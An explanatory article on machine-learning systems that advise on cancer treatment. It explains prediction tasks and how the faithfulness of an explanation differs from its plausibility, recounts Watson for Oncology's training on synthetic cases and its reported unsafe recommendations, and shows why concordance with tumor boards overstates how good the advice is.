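# Machine-learning advice on cancer treatment and how clinicians can check its explanations

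## What do these systems predict, and what counts as an explanation?

Machine-learning systems for cancer treatment take a patient's record and return advice on what to do next. The advice may be a single treatment, a ranked list, a risk figure or several paragraphs of argument. Hospitals have tried such software since the 2010s. The most studied system is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatment options into ranked groups. Many newer studies test language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write their recommendations in prose.

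Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 59 studies of these systems, with 23,158 patients in total. They grouped the systems mainly by how they were built, into decision trees, encoded medical knowledge, Watson for Oncology, language models and others. A clinician who wants to check a piece of advice needs the systems grouped by what they predict. Some predict what experts would choose and others predict what will happen to the patient, and these predictions can be wrong in different ways.

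The clinician remains responsible for the decision in either case. In October 2026, no AI tool had approval to determine a lung cancer patient's treatment, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026).

### How doctors choose a cancer treatment

The choice of treatment starts with stage, the extent of the cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Staging* describes the TNM system, which most hospitals use. T stands for the size and extent of the main tumor, N for the number of nearby lymph nodes that contain cancer, and M for spread to other parts of the body. For many cancers, doctors combine these into stages 0 to IV. A cancer keeps the stage it had at diagnosis even if it later spreads, so software that takes only the stage from a record can miss later spread.

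Biomarkers are genes, proteins and other substances that carry information about the cancer, and some affect how well a treatment works. For example, patients whose cancer has certain changes in the EGFR gene can get drugs that target those changes (National Cancer Institute, *Biomarker Testing for Cancer Treatment*). In breast cancer, pathologists routinely test for receptors for the hormones estrogen and progesterone, and for a protein called HER2. Hormone-receptor-positive tumors may be treated with endocrine therapy, which blocks those hormones or lowers their levels, and the HER2 result helps doctors decide whether to use drugs that target that protein. Another test, Oncotype DX, measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumor and combines the results into a single recurrence score.

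Doctors also count lines of therapy, meaning the position of a treatment in the sequence a patient has had. A drug that suits a patient as a first treatment may be a poor choice after two others have failed. Saini and Twelves (2021) noted in *Determining lines of therapy in patients with solid cancers* that oncology had no accepted criteria for counting lines, and proposed some. Two hospitals can therefore record the same history as a different number of lines, and a system trained on one hospital's records may misinterpret the other's.

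Guidelines, such as those of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), are published decision pathways that tie these facts to treatments for a cancer type. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, an evidence summary for clinicians, contains similar rules. For a postmenopausal woman with hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer in her lymph nodes, it lists chemotherapy as indicated if the recurrence score is above 25 and as not indicated at 25 or below. For women without cancer in the nodes, it describes the decision at scores above 11 and up to 25 as complex and dependent on age, tumor features and the patient's preference.

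Complex cases go to a tumor board, also called a multidisciplinary team. The National Cancer Institute's *tumor board review* describes medical and radiation oncologists, surgeons, pathologists, radiologists and others meeting to agree on a plan. Wu and colleagues call these meetings the standard of care for complex cancers. They also describe boards under strain from growing caseloads, limited time and fatigue, and this strain is a large part of the argument for using software.

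The board often has good reason to depart from a guideline. In a Dutch study that Wu and colleagues summarize, clinicians compared board decisions with Oncoguide, a program that encodes guidelines as decision trees. For colorectal cancer, the reasons the boards gave for departing from the guidelines were enrolment in a clinical trial (ten cases), particular features of the tumor (four), the patient's other illnesses (three), the patient's age (one) and an outdated guideline (one).

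Patients' wishes often come in later still. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* describes diagnostic pathways so fast that many patients have not yet heard their diagnosis when the board discusses them, so nobody at the meeting knows what they would prefer. *The initiation of the second-step intradisciplinary tumor board discussion* reviews work by Hollunder and colleagues, who found that doctors carried out only 80.1% of board decisions in full. Most of the changes were due to patients' wishes, early deaths and individual doctors' worries about comorbidity or serious side effects. A system that works from the board's papers cannot use information they leave out, such as preferences the patient has not yet expressed.

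### An invented case

A hypothetical patient helps show how the kinds of output differ. She is 58 and past menopause, and has hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer that has spread to one lymph node. Surgeons have removed the tumor, and she will take endocrine therapy. The remaining decision is whether to add chemotherapy. A hypothetical model estimates her risk of recurrence within ten years at 30% without chemotherapy and 26% with it.

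The gap is 4 percentage points. If both figures are right and chemotherapy never causes a recurrence, then of 100 women like her, 70 would stay free of recurrence with or without treatment, 26 would have a recurrence either way, and 4 would avoid one because of the treatment. Doctors would therefore have to treat 25 such women to prevent one recurrence, and all 25 would bear the side effects. Given the same numbers, some women would choose chemotherapy and others would refuse it.

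A real clinic would probably order a gene test, and the score would change both percentages. The invented record has no score, so neither percentage takes one into account.

### Four tasks

Some systems take in a patient's characteristics and copy the treatment choice that a board or guideline would make. Oncoguide does this by following a guideline's branches, while other programs learn from past decisions. Researchers score the output as correct if it matches the reference decision, which is the choice made by humans or a guideline. The share of cases that match is called the concordance. A matching output can still be a bad choice if the reference decision was bad. For the invented patient, the output would be "chemotherapy" or "no chemotherapy", and anyone could check it against the board's decision on the afternoon of the meeting. None of the other three tasks can be scored so quickly,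 which helps explain why so many studies measure concordance.

A model that predicts outcomes uses a patient's characteristics and, if it is well designed, the treatment she will have to estimate the probability of an event by a certain date, such as a 30% risk of recurrence within ten years. One patient cannot prove that figure wrong, since a 30% risk is compatible with recurrence and with its absence, so researchers check predictions in large groups. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 women with a predicted risk of 30% should have a recurrence. The model should also rank patients well, so that those who have the event tend to get higher predicted risks than those who do not. Researchers usually measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order.

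Prognosis is perhaps the most explored use of explainable machine learning in cancer research, according to Ladbury, Zarinshenas and colleagues (2022) in *Utilization of model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology*. They attribute this to the large registries that already hold outcome data. The results can be modest. In one study they describe, a model of one-year survival in pancreatic cancer reached an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.586 for the standard staging system.

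A treatment effect is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with a treatment and without it. A model that estimates this effect may use the same inputs as an outcome model, but it compares two possible outcomes, only one of which the patient will experience. For the invented patient, the effect is the 4-point reduction in recurrence risk, which matters more to her decision than the 30% does. The estimate is correct if, among many comparable women, those who have chemotherapy have 4 fewer recurrences per 100 than those who do not.

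Patients with similar risks can benefit differently from the same treatment, so a high risk doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit. The RxPONDER trial randomly assigned women with hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative, node-positive cancer and recurrence scores of 25 or less to endocrine therapy alone or with chemotherapy. According to the National Cancer Institute, 91.9% of postmenopausal women and 89.0% of premenopausal women on endocrine therapy alone were alive and free of invasive disease at five years. Chemotherapy raised the premenopausal figure to 94.2% but left the postmenopausal figure almost unchanged at 91.6%. An outcome model trained only on the women without chemotherapy could have predicted their risks well without showing this difference in benefit.

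Oncologists distinguish prognostic biomarkers, which indicate how the disease is likely to progress, from predictive ones, which indicate whether a particular treatment will help. A marker can be prognostic without being predictive. The review *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* reports that, within the RxPONDER trial's range of recurrence scores from 0 to 25, the score did not significantly predict who benefited from chemotherapy. In a talk covered by ASCO AI in Oncology, Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, said that a predictive marker should ideally be validated in a randomized trial with at least two arms, in which the treatment's effect differs with the marker.

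Clinicians already have a tool that gives the same kind of output as the invented model. RSClin N+, from the US cancer trials group SWOG, combines the recurrence score with tumor size, grade (how abnormal the cells look), number of involved nodes and age. It estimates the risk of recurrence on endocrine therapy alone and how much chemotherapy would lower that risk. The ASCO Post's *Novel Prognostic Tool in Hormone Receptor–Positive, HER2-Negative, Node-Positive Breast Cancer* reports that the developers used data on 5,283 patients from two randomized trials, with a five-year outcome. They then compared the tool's risk estimates with what happened to 573 patients in an Israeli registry and found close agreement. This is good evidence for the risk estimates but weaker evidence for the estimated benefit of chemotherapy, because the women in the registry were not randomly assigned to treatment.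 The company that sells the gene test paid for part of the work.

Language models take a description of the case, sometimes with guideline text attached, and recommend a treatment with an argument for it. The treatment may be right even when the argument misstates the patient's record, cites a trial for something its investigators did not find, or draws a conclusion that does not follow. If a language model advised chemotherapy for the invented patient because RxPONDER showed a benefit in node-positive disease, its claim about the trial would be true of the premenopausal participants but false of women like her. The same text may also contain the other three kinds of claim (what guidelines recommend, how high her risk is, and how much chemotherapy would lower it), and each needs its own check.

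Confusing these tasks does practical harm. Clinicians can mistake a program that reproduces a tumor board's recommendations well for one that finds the best treatment, or take an accurate risk estimate as a reason to treat.

### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is whatever a system shows to justify its output, such as a list of patient features with weights, a set of similar past cases, cited papers or written reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Readers tend to confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

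Suppose the invented model shows the involved lymph node as the main reason for its 30%, when the figure actually came mostly from a code for the hospital that sent the sample. Any oncologist would find that explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful. A display with the hospital code at the top would look absurd, yet it would be faithful and far more useful, because the oncologist would know to distrust the number. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case of all.

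Faithfulness is also different from medical correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness (2023)* quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the answer. A system can accurately report its own bad reasoning, or give a textbook argument that played no part in its calculation.

### Why the advice is hard to check

The invented patient's outcome is ten years away. Such delays are a problem even for large trials. OPTIMA, which enrolled 4,429 patients with her broad type of cancer, tested whether a gene test could spare some of them chemotherapy. Its investigators presented results in 2026, after a median follow-up of 4.0 years. In The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial*, the breast cancer specialist Jame Abraham cautioned that some would call this too short for estrogen-receptor-positive disease. Robert Stein, who presented the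 trial, answered that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears in the first five years. A hospital that waited that long to learn whether a program's advice was good would probably be using a different program by then.

Her doctors would learn almost nothing about whether the advice was right by waiting to see how she does, because nobody can see how she would have done with the other choice. If she has chemotherapy and is well at 68, she is one of the 74 in 100 who stay free of recurrence with treatment, but 70 of those 74 would have done so without it. If she declines and the cancer returns, she is one of the 30 in 100 who have a recurrence without chemotherapy, and 26 of those 30 would have had one even with it.

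The people who check the advice when it is given may also have no more information than the system. A board can tell whether a program has reproduced its decision, but it has no independent knowledge of whether chemotherapy would give this woman a benefit of 4 points, 1 point or none, because its members rely on much the same trials as the model's developers. If they disagree with the model, either could be wrong. The explanation is then the main thing left for them to examine, and they can judge only whether it sounds plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation.

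## How did Watson for Oncology reach its recommendations, and what went wrong?

In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to train IBM's Watson software to recommend treatments. Watson was already famous for winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM marketed the cancer product, Watson for Oncology, as a machine that could sift large amounts of data and find new approaches to care. The product attached published papers to the treatments it listed, and a doctor could easily take those papers for the reasons behind the advice. The papers could explain why the software recommended a treatment only if it had used them to choose that treatment, rather than looking them up afterwards.

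### From the patient's record to a ranked list

IBM built Watson to extract facts from doctors' notes, but hospital staff often typed the facts in themselves. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse entered each patient's data and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson", according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar routine at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, where nurses typed in the data and an oncologist checked the entries. IBM told STAT that the software could summarize a substantial amount of text from patient records, but a clinician had to verify the information.

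The software worked with attributes, single facts about the patient or the tumor. Its breast cancer module had 270 of them, including family history, other illnesses, genetic profile, earlier treatments and organ function. Experts had verified that evidence supported using each one, and the software used only those relevant to the case. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, tested Watson in the Netherlands and found that it needed at least 13 variables to give advice on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. Doctors can check this step well by comparing the attributes with the patient's record.

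The software gave no advice for some patients. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports that, in lung cancer, these included patients with isolated metastatic tumors and patients with driver mutations (genetic changes that make a cancer grow) whose disease had progressed during treatment for metastatic cancer. Giving no advice is safer than giving poor advice, but it leaves doctors without help in some difficult cases. Keikes and colleagues point out that doctors may want advice most in unusual cases, where software that learns from examples tends to perform worst.

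For the remaining patients, Watson sorted treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (yellow or orange) and "not recommended" (red). Published descriptions of the green group differ. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), which had IBM employees among its authors, defines it as Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 cases, defines it as treatment strongly supported by evidence. The two definitions agree only where the hospital's preferences follow strong evidence.

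STAT's reporters watched a training session in which three oncologists from the hospital discussed with five IBM engineers what to recommend for bladder cancer that persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not lengthen their lives. The radiation oncologist, Marisa Kollmeier, said it was hard to know whether to mark an option green without evidence, and that there was not a randomized trial for every decision. The doctors had to choose despite the lack of evidence. A doctor elsewhere who later saw a green option could not tell from its color whether it was based on a large trial or on the judgment of the doctors in that session.

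### Did the attached papers determine the ranking?

The clearest account in a primary paper comes from Suwanvecho and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM. They describe a set of training cases as the "source of ground truth for the system", meaning that the software treated the answers in those cases as correct. They say the software also searched journals and guidelines for articles that matched both the patient's characteristics and the treatments under consideration. This search needed a list of treatments to start from, so it cannot have produced the list, although it could have influenced the order of the treatments.

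STAT's reporters stated more firmly that the recommendation came from how the hospital's doctors had trained the software, which then searched the literature for supporting studies.

IBM's promotional material gave a different impression. An illustration the company supplied for *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, in The ASCO Post, describes Watson as ranking treatments by the level of supporting evidence, which Memorial Sloan Kettering had curated. McNamara and colleagues write more vaguely that Watson reviewed more than 300 medical journals and textbooks to develop its breast cancer options, guided by expert training.

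None of these accounts gives the rule that turned a patient's attributes into a ranking, and Keikes and colleagues note that outsiders could not examine the software's reasoning. Suwanvecho and colleagues' account deserves the most weight, because it is specific and IBM's employees had no commercial reason to understate how much the software learned from the literature. The hospital's doctors most likely determined the ranking by training the software, and the software retrieved papers to support it.

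Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when it had. The study that Watson attached showed that the drug worked in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, so it did not support the recommendation. Kang could not find out why the software had chosen the drug. The doctors in New York might have had a good reason for using taxanes in patients without lymph node spread, or the software might have failed to distinguish between the two groups, and the study did not show which explanation was right.

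A doctor could still read the papers to judge whether the treatment had worked in similar patients. Sujal Shah, an oncologist at Jupiter, said that the papers Watson supplied for a 73-year-old with lung cancer made him more confident in a chemotherapy regimen his team had already identified. That confidence was reasonable if the papers were sound and fitted the patient, but he could have gained it by reading the same papers in a library. He could not learn from them how Watson had reached its choice. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the papers could make a recommendation plausible without being a faithful explanation of it.

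### Training on invented patients

The training determined Watson's advice, so the quality of the training mattered more than the number of journals in the database. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*, the doctors and the software each scored the possible treatments for a case green, yellow or red during training. The team most feared that one side would score a treatment red and the other green, but disagreements between yellow and green were more common. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, said the doctors sometimes decided that Watson had been right and they had been wrong.

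Many of the cases used to train Watson for Oncology were "synthetic", meaning that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering and IBM engineers wrote them about hypothetical patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) made the details public. It reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented inside the company in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, and the team chose the number of cases without input from statisticians. The slides listed case counts for eight cancers as of July 2017, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

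For the Dutch test, Keikes and colleagues also wrote synthetic patients, and they needed 190 to cover the relevant combinations of facts for a single decision, whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for stage I to III colon cancer. Watson's trainers had 106 cases for all of ovarian cancer. Watson also drew on NCCN guidelines, so it did not have to learn everything from cases, and Wu and colleagues class it as a knowledge-based system with limited machine learning. Even so, a rare combination of illnesses could easily be missing from so few cases.

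STAT's reporters found that Watson was trained on which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not on whether patients lived, died or survived longer than similar patients. It therefore copied the doctors' choices without learning which treatments worked best, and its advice could be no better informed than theirs. Nigam Shah, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told STAT that users believed they were getting the whole hospital's consensus when they were getting that of a small group within it.

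### The case for synthetic patients

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of synthetic cases. It told STAT that the team had first trained the software on historical cases in 2014, but that IBM then judged synthetic ones better suited. The hospital argued that old records do not necessarily reflect the newest treatments, because standards of care change so quickly. Synthetic cases also let the trainers include a wider range of treatments than the hospital's patients had received. The hospital added that the doctors had designed the cases to represent groups of its real patients.

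Some evidence suggests that treatment decisions go out of date quickly. In December 2016 IBM described a study at Manipal Hospitals in India in which Watson agreed with 73% of the decisions a tumor board had made two years earlier. The board then reviewed the old cases using current science, and IBM reported 90% agreement as the study's result. IBM was reporting on its own product, but the difference would be expected if practice had changed in the meantime.

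The Manipal study also suggests an alternative to inventing patients. Doctors could have kept the patient descriptions from old records and replaced the treatments, which may be out of date, with those they would choose today, much as the Manipal board did. Synthetic patients have only the complications that their writers think of. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want to see evidence that the synthetic data represented real patients. The hospital's statement about how it designed the cases does not provide that evidence.

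Synthetic cases also go out of date, so the hospital had to keep rewriting them to preserve their advantage over old records, and its trainers had trouble keeping up. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation. Updating Watson took longer because the trainers had to add new literature and new cases. Norden's slides also described the software as slow to adapt to new findings. According to several Chinese studies, the hospital's team updated Watson every one to two months. Some old advice still remained. In the Thai study, a panel of oncologists rejected Watson's recommendation for a patient with stage III rectal cancer as out of date, and also rejected the treatment that the patient's own doctors had chosen.

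IBM described the training differently in public. Product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data on past patients and their results. The full history may be more mixed than either side's summary. *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), an early conference abstract, describes a lung cancer prototype built from both manufactured cases and anonymized patient cases, and STAT's reporters were told in 2017 that later training sessions on bladder cancer would use real cases.

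### One hospital's preferences

Seidman openly acknowledged the influence of the hospital's doctors, calling it "a very unapologetic bias", and argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomized trials. This is a serious argument where no trial exists, especially for rare cancers that most doctors seldom see. But experienced doctors at other hospitals disagree about treatment, and Watson's users could not see which recommendations depended on the views of one group.

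According to Norden's slides, the hospital's recommendations departed from NCCN guidelines and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". This was not true of every cancer. Keikes and colleagues found no case among their 190 in which Watson favored chemotherapy that the NCCN guideline did not support, but in 69 it recommended chemotherapy that the Dutch guideline did not. A Dutch doctor could not have known from the ranking alone that the disagreement was between two countries' guidelines. Insurance coverage was also a problem in South Korea, where researchers reported in 2017 that the national system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

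### The 2017 slides and the bevacizumab case

Norden's slides contained harsher findings. They reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", and criticized the design of IBM's studies of whether Watson agreed with doctors. STAT saw portions of the two presentations and published its account in July 2018.

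In the best-known example, Watson recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin) for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The drug's label carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind in the United States, that it could cause severe or fatal hemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Watson's red category was supposed to contain treatments with contraindications like this one. STAT did not report why the software failed to put the drug there.

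Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that the advice did not concern a real patient. If so, the testers found the error, as they were supposed to. The hospital also stressed that Watson was meant to supplement a doctor's judgment. That is a fair defense for this error, because any oncologist who knew about the bleeding could catch the mistake from the drug's label, without any explanation from the software. It is harder to catch a recommendation for an acceptable-looking regimen when another would work better, because the doctor has no label warning to check.

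A similar problem arose in the records of real patients. The panel in the Thai study rejected a Watson regimen containing bevacizumab for a patient with stage IV lung cancer, because it could cause bleeding and cost more than the treatment the patient had received. The panel accepted the same regimen for another patient, aged 70, so its objection depended on the patient. The patients' doctors had chosen treatments without seeing Watson's advice, so the comparison put nobody at risk.

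STAT noted that the slides did not mention any harm to patients. This does not show that no patient was harmed, because the slides dealt with training and customers' complaints, and clinicians can rarely tell from one patient's outcome that the advice was poor.

IBM answered that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year and had added national guidelines for cancers including colon and liver. It also called the report an out-of-date snapshot of Watson, according to HealthExec. The slides were a year old by then, so the complaint has some merit. But the number of releases does not show whether the unsafe recommendations had stopped. The company's executives had also praised the product in public while its own specialists were criticizing it.

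Norden proposed that IBM add more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number. Alternatively, he suggested, IBM could base its recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country, and mark where Memorial Sloan Kettering preferred something else. This second remedy would have helped users check the advice by showing whether a recommendation came from a guideline or from the hospital's own practice. STAT could not establish whether IBM had adopted either remedy.

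Norden left in August 2017 for Cota, a company that worked with IBM to show doctors how similar patients had been treated and how long they had survived. McNamara and colleagues, who included Norden, tried the combined product on 88 breast cancer cases. In 17 of them, Watson did not recommend the most common treatment among similar patients. The researchers saw this as a sign that doctors needed decision support. It could equally mean that Watson's trainers had unusual preferences, and a doctor comparing the two results could not tell which explanation was right.

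### The separate project at MD Anderson

Accounts of Watson's failure often include the Oncology Expert Advisor, a different product from Watson for Oncology, developed at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. MD Anderson (2013) announced in October 2013 that the system would use IBM's technology to give clinicians in the center's network access to the center's expertise. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on the project, much of the money on outside consultants, and canceled its partnership with IBM in February 2017.

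A later audit found several violations of procurement rules under the project's leader, Lynda Chin, who had left before the project was cancelled. The findings concern how the hospital bought services, so they are not evidence about the quality of any treatment advice. This is especially true for Watson for Oncology, which IBM said it had developed separately.

Chin told STAT that her team spent many hours teaching the software to cope with the acronyms, shorthand and errors in medical records. The team also had too few patients to learn which groups responded to which treatments. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer were too few, she said, because the useful patterns lay in small subgroups. Her project aimed to learn from patients' results, but Watson for Oncology's training did not.

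### Spread and withdrawal

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in Asia a few years after the 2012 agreement, when the software covered only a handful of cancers. By September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, but only two were in the United States. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. In July 2018 IBM claimed that 230 hospitals used the software and that it covered 13 cancers.

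Some of these hospitals misunderstood what they had bought. The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like a "worldwide consultation". A doctor at the same hospital privately told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

Doctors' ability to question the advice also varied. Bumrungrad's oncologists saw little point in teaching the software their local treatments only to have it repeat them. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who managed Bumrungrad's Watson program and whose company was the majority owner of UB Songdo, said the Mongolian hospital's patients were benefiting from top-level expertise. They may well have been, since they would otherwise have been treated by generalists with little or no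 cancer training, but those generalists were also the users least able to notice a bad recommendation.

IBM kept promoting the product after the 2018 report. IBM and its partners presented 22 studies of Watson at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's annual meeting in 2019, according to OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology*. IBM later withdrew the product, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Watson for Oncology still accounts for 26 of the 59 studies in the review by Wu and colleagues.

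## Does agreement with a tumor board show that the advice is right?

Most of the published evidence on Watson for Oncology consists of concordance figures. Researchers entered patients' records into the software and calculated how often its advice matched what a tumor board, or sometimes a single doctor, had chosen. A high percentage doesn't by itself show that the advice was right, because boards can be wrong and researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count as a match.

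### What counts as a match

The researchers' choices affect both the number of matches and the number of cases scored.

Watson sorted treatments into three groups, so researchers had to decide which groups counted as agreement. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson's chemotherapy advice with the board's decisions for 69 patients at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea. The board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" options in 46.4% of cases. When the researchers also counted options marked "for consideration", agreement rose to 87.0%. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found a similar rise, from 41.5% to 87.7%, in 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at the same hospital.

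*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. It reported that Watson agreed with the tumor board in 52.74% of cases when only "recommended" options counted, and in 81.52% when "for consideration" options counted too. The higher figure comes from only eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, and conflicts with the paper's own counts by cancer stage, which give 84.2%. Seven of the studies gave a full breakdown for 1,738 patients, which allows a fairer comparison. Among these patients, agreement was 55.2% for "recommended" options alone and 84.1% with "for consideration" options included. Watson marked the board's treatment "not recommended" in another 9.6% of these cases and did not list it at all in 6.3%.

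The loose count can hide bad advice, though it is defensible because Watson's "for consideration" group was meant to contain acceptable alternatives. If Watson puts a dangerous regimen in the green group and the board's choice in the yellow group, the case counts as a match and nobody scores the dangerous regimen. Watson's advice to give bevacizumab to a man with severe bleeding could have gone unnoticed in a concordance study this way. Longer lists also produce more matches. A program that marks six of ten possible regimens as acceptable will match 60% of choices made at random.

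Counting partial matches raises the same problem. Lung Cancer Assistant, a British program, had one component that followed guideline rules and another that used probabilities. Its developers compared both with the recorded treatment of 4,020 patients. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that the guideline component matched exactly in 57% of cases and the probabilistic one in 27%. With partial matches included, the figures were 79% and 76%. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures would think the components performed almost equally well.

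Concordance also depends on which patients researchers leave out. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020), Tian, Liu and colleagues started with 373 patients with gastric cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. They removed 63 whose cases Watson did not cover and 75 with incomplete records, and found concordance of 54.5% in the other 235. Counting the 63 uncovered cases as failures to match would have lowered the figure to 43.0%. A hospital considering buying the software needs to know both figures, because its board will have to treat the uncovered patients too.

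*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a Shanghai study of 250 patients, also excluded cases that Watson did not support and reported concordance of 91%. During the study, the researchers sent suggestions to Watson's suppliers, who updated the software. In March 2017, for example, they asked that Watson stop advising chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80, and they recorded the change as made the same month. Concordance then rose for most types of treatment, although it fell slightly for some of them over the last 50 patients. Some of the updates probably improved the advice, but adapting software to a board's preferences will raise its concordance with that board even if the advice gets no better.

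### Chance and the mix of cases

Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a board recommends chemotherapy for 80% of its patients, and a program also recommends it for 80%, picked at random. Both recommend chemotherapy in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and neither does in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree 68% of the time, even though the program uses no patient information. A program that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would agree with the board more often, in 80% of cases.

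Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The random program's 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0. If a better program with the same 80% rate agreed with the board in 88% of cases, its kappa would be (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

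Kim and colleagues reported a kappa as well as percentages. A gastroenterologist judged whether each regimen from Watson and from the board complied with the NCCN guideline. Nearly all of them did, but kappa was only 0.255. The published totals produce this value if Watson and the board got the same verdict in 64 of the 69 cases (92.8%), because chance alone would give 90.3%. Very few regimens broke the guideline, so this kappa depends on a handful of cases and is imprecise. Still, it shows that agreement above 90% can be only slightly better than chance when almost every case has the same answer.

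A high average can also hide frequent disagreement in the cases that matter most. Suppose a board discusses 80 routine cases and 20 hard ones, and a program matches it in 98% of the routine cases and 50% of the hard ones. Overall concordance would be about 88% (78.4 + 10 = 88.4 expected matches out of 100). A program that matched the board in 88% of both routine and hard cases would get the same score. If the researchers left out the hard cases, the first program's score would rise to 98%.

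Wu and colleagues summarize a Chinese study of breast cancer in which Zhao and colleagues found that Watson matched the tumor board for 77% of 200 patients having treatment after surgery, but for only 27.5% of 102 patients with metastatic disease. The combined figure would be about 60%, which is far from the result in either group.

### What the studies found

Wu and colleagues reviewed 59 studies, 26 of them on Watson, and report that concordance in the Watson studies ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. But their table contains a lower figure, 11.9% for gastric cancer. Both the 11.9% and the 95.83% come from a study in China by N. Zhou and colleagues, in which Watson matched the doctors' choice for 5 of 42 patients with gastric cancer and 23 of 24 with ovarian cancer. With so few patients, one different decision would have moved the ovarian figure by 4 percentage points.

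The 23.2% comes from Y. Y. Kim and colleagues, who compared Watson's advice with the actual treatment of 95 patients with breast cancer. Oehring and colleagues explain that Watson did not have the results of a gene-expression test in that comparison, and that agreement improved once the researchers added them. Agreement was therefore low partly because Watson was missing information.

Reviews also report different concordance figures for the same studies. For N. Zhou and colleagues' breast cancer patients, Wu and colleagues report 64.2% and Oehring and colleagues report 82%.

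Programs that follow guidelines as decision trees mostly agreed with tumor boards more often than Watson did, in 81% to 99% of cases. The exception was a program for skin cancer, which matched the board in 45.1% of cases. High agreement is expected when the board is trying to follow the same guideline as the program. It shows that the program's developers encoded the guideline correctly, but not that the guideline is right.

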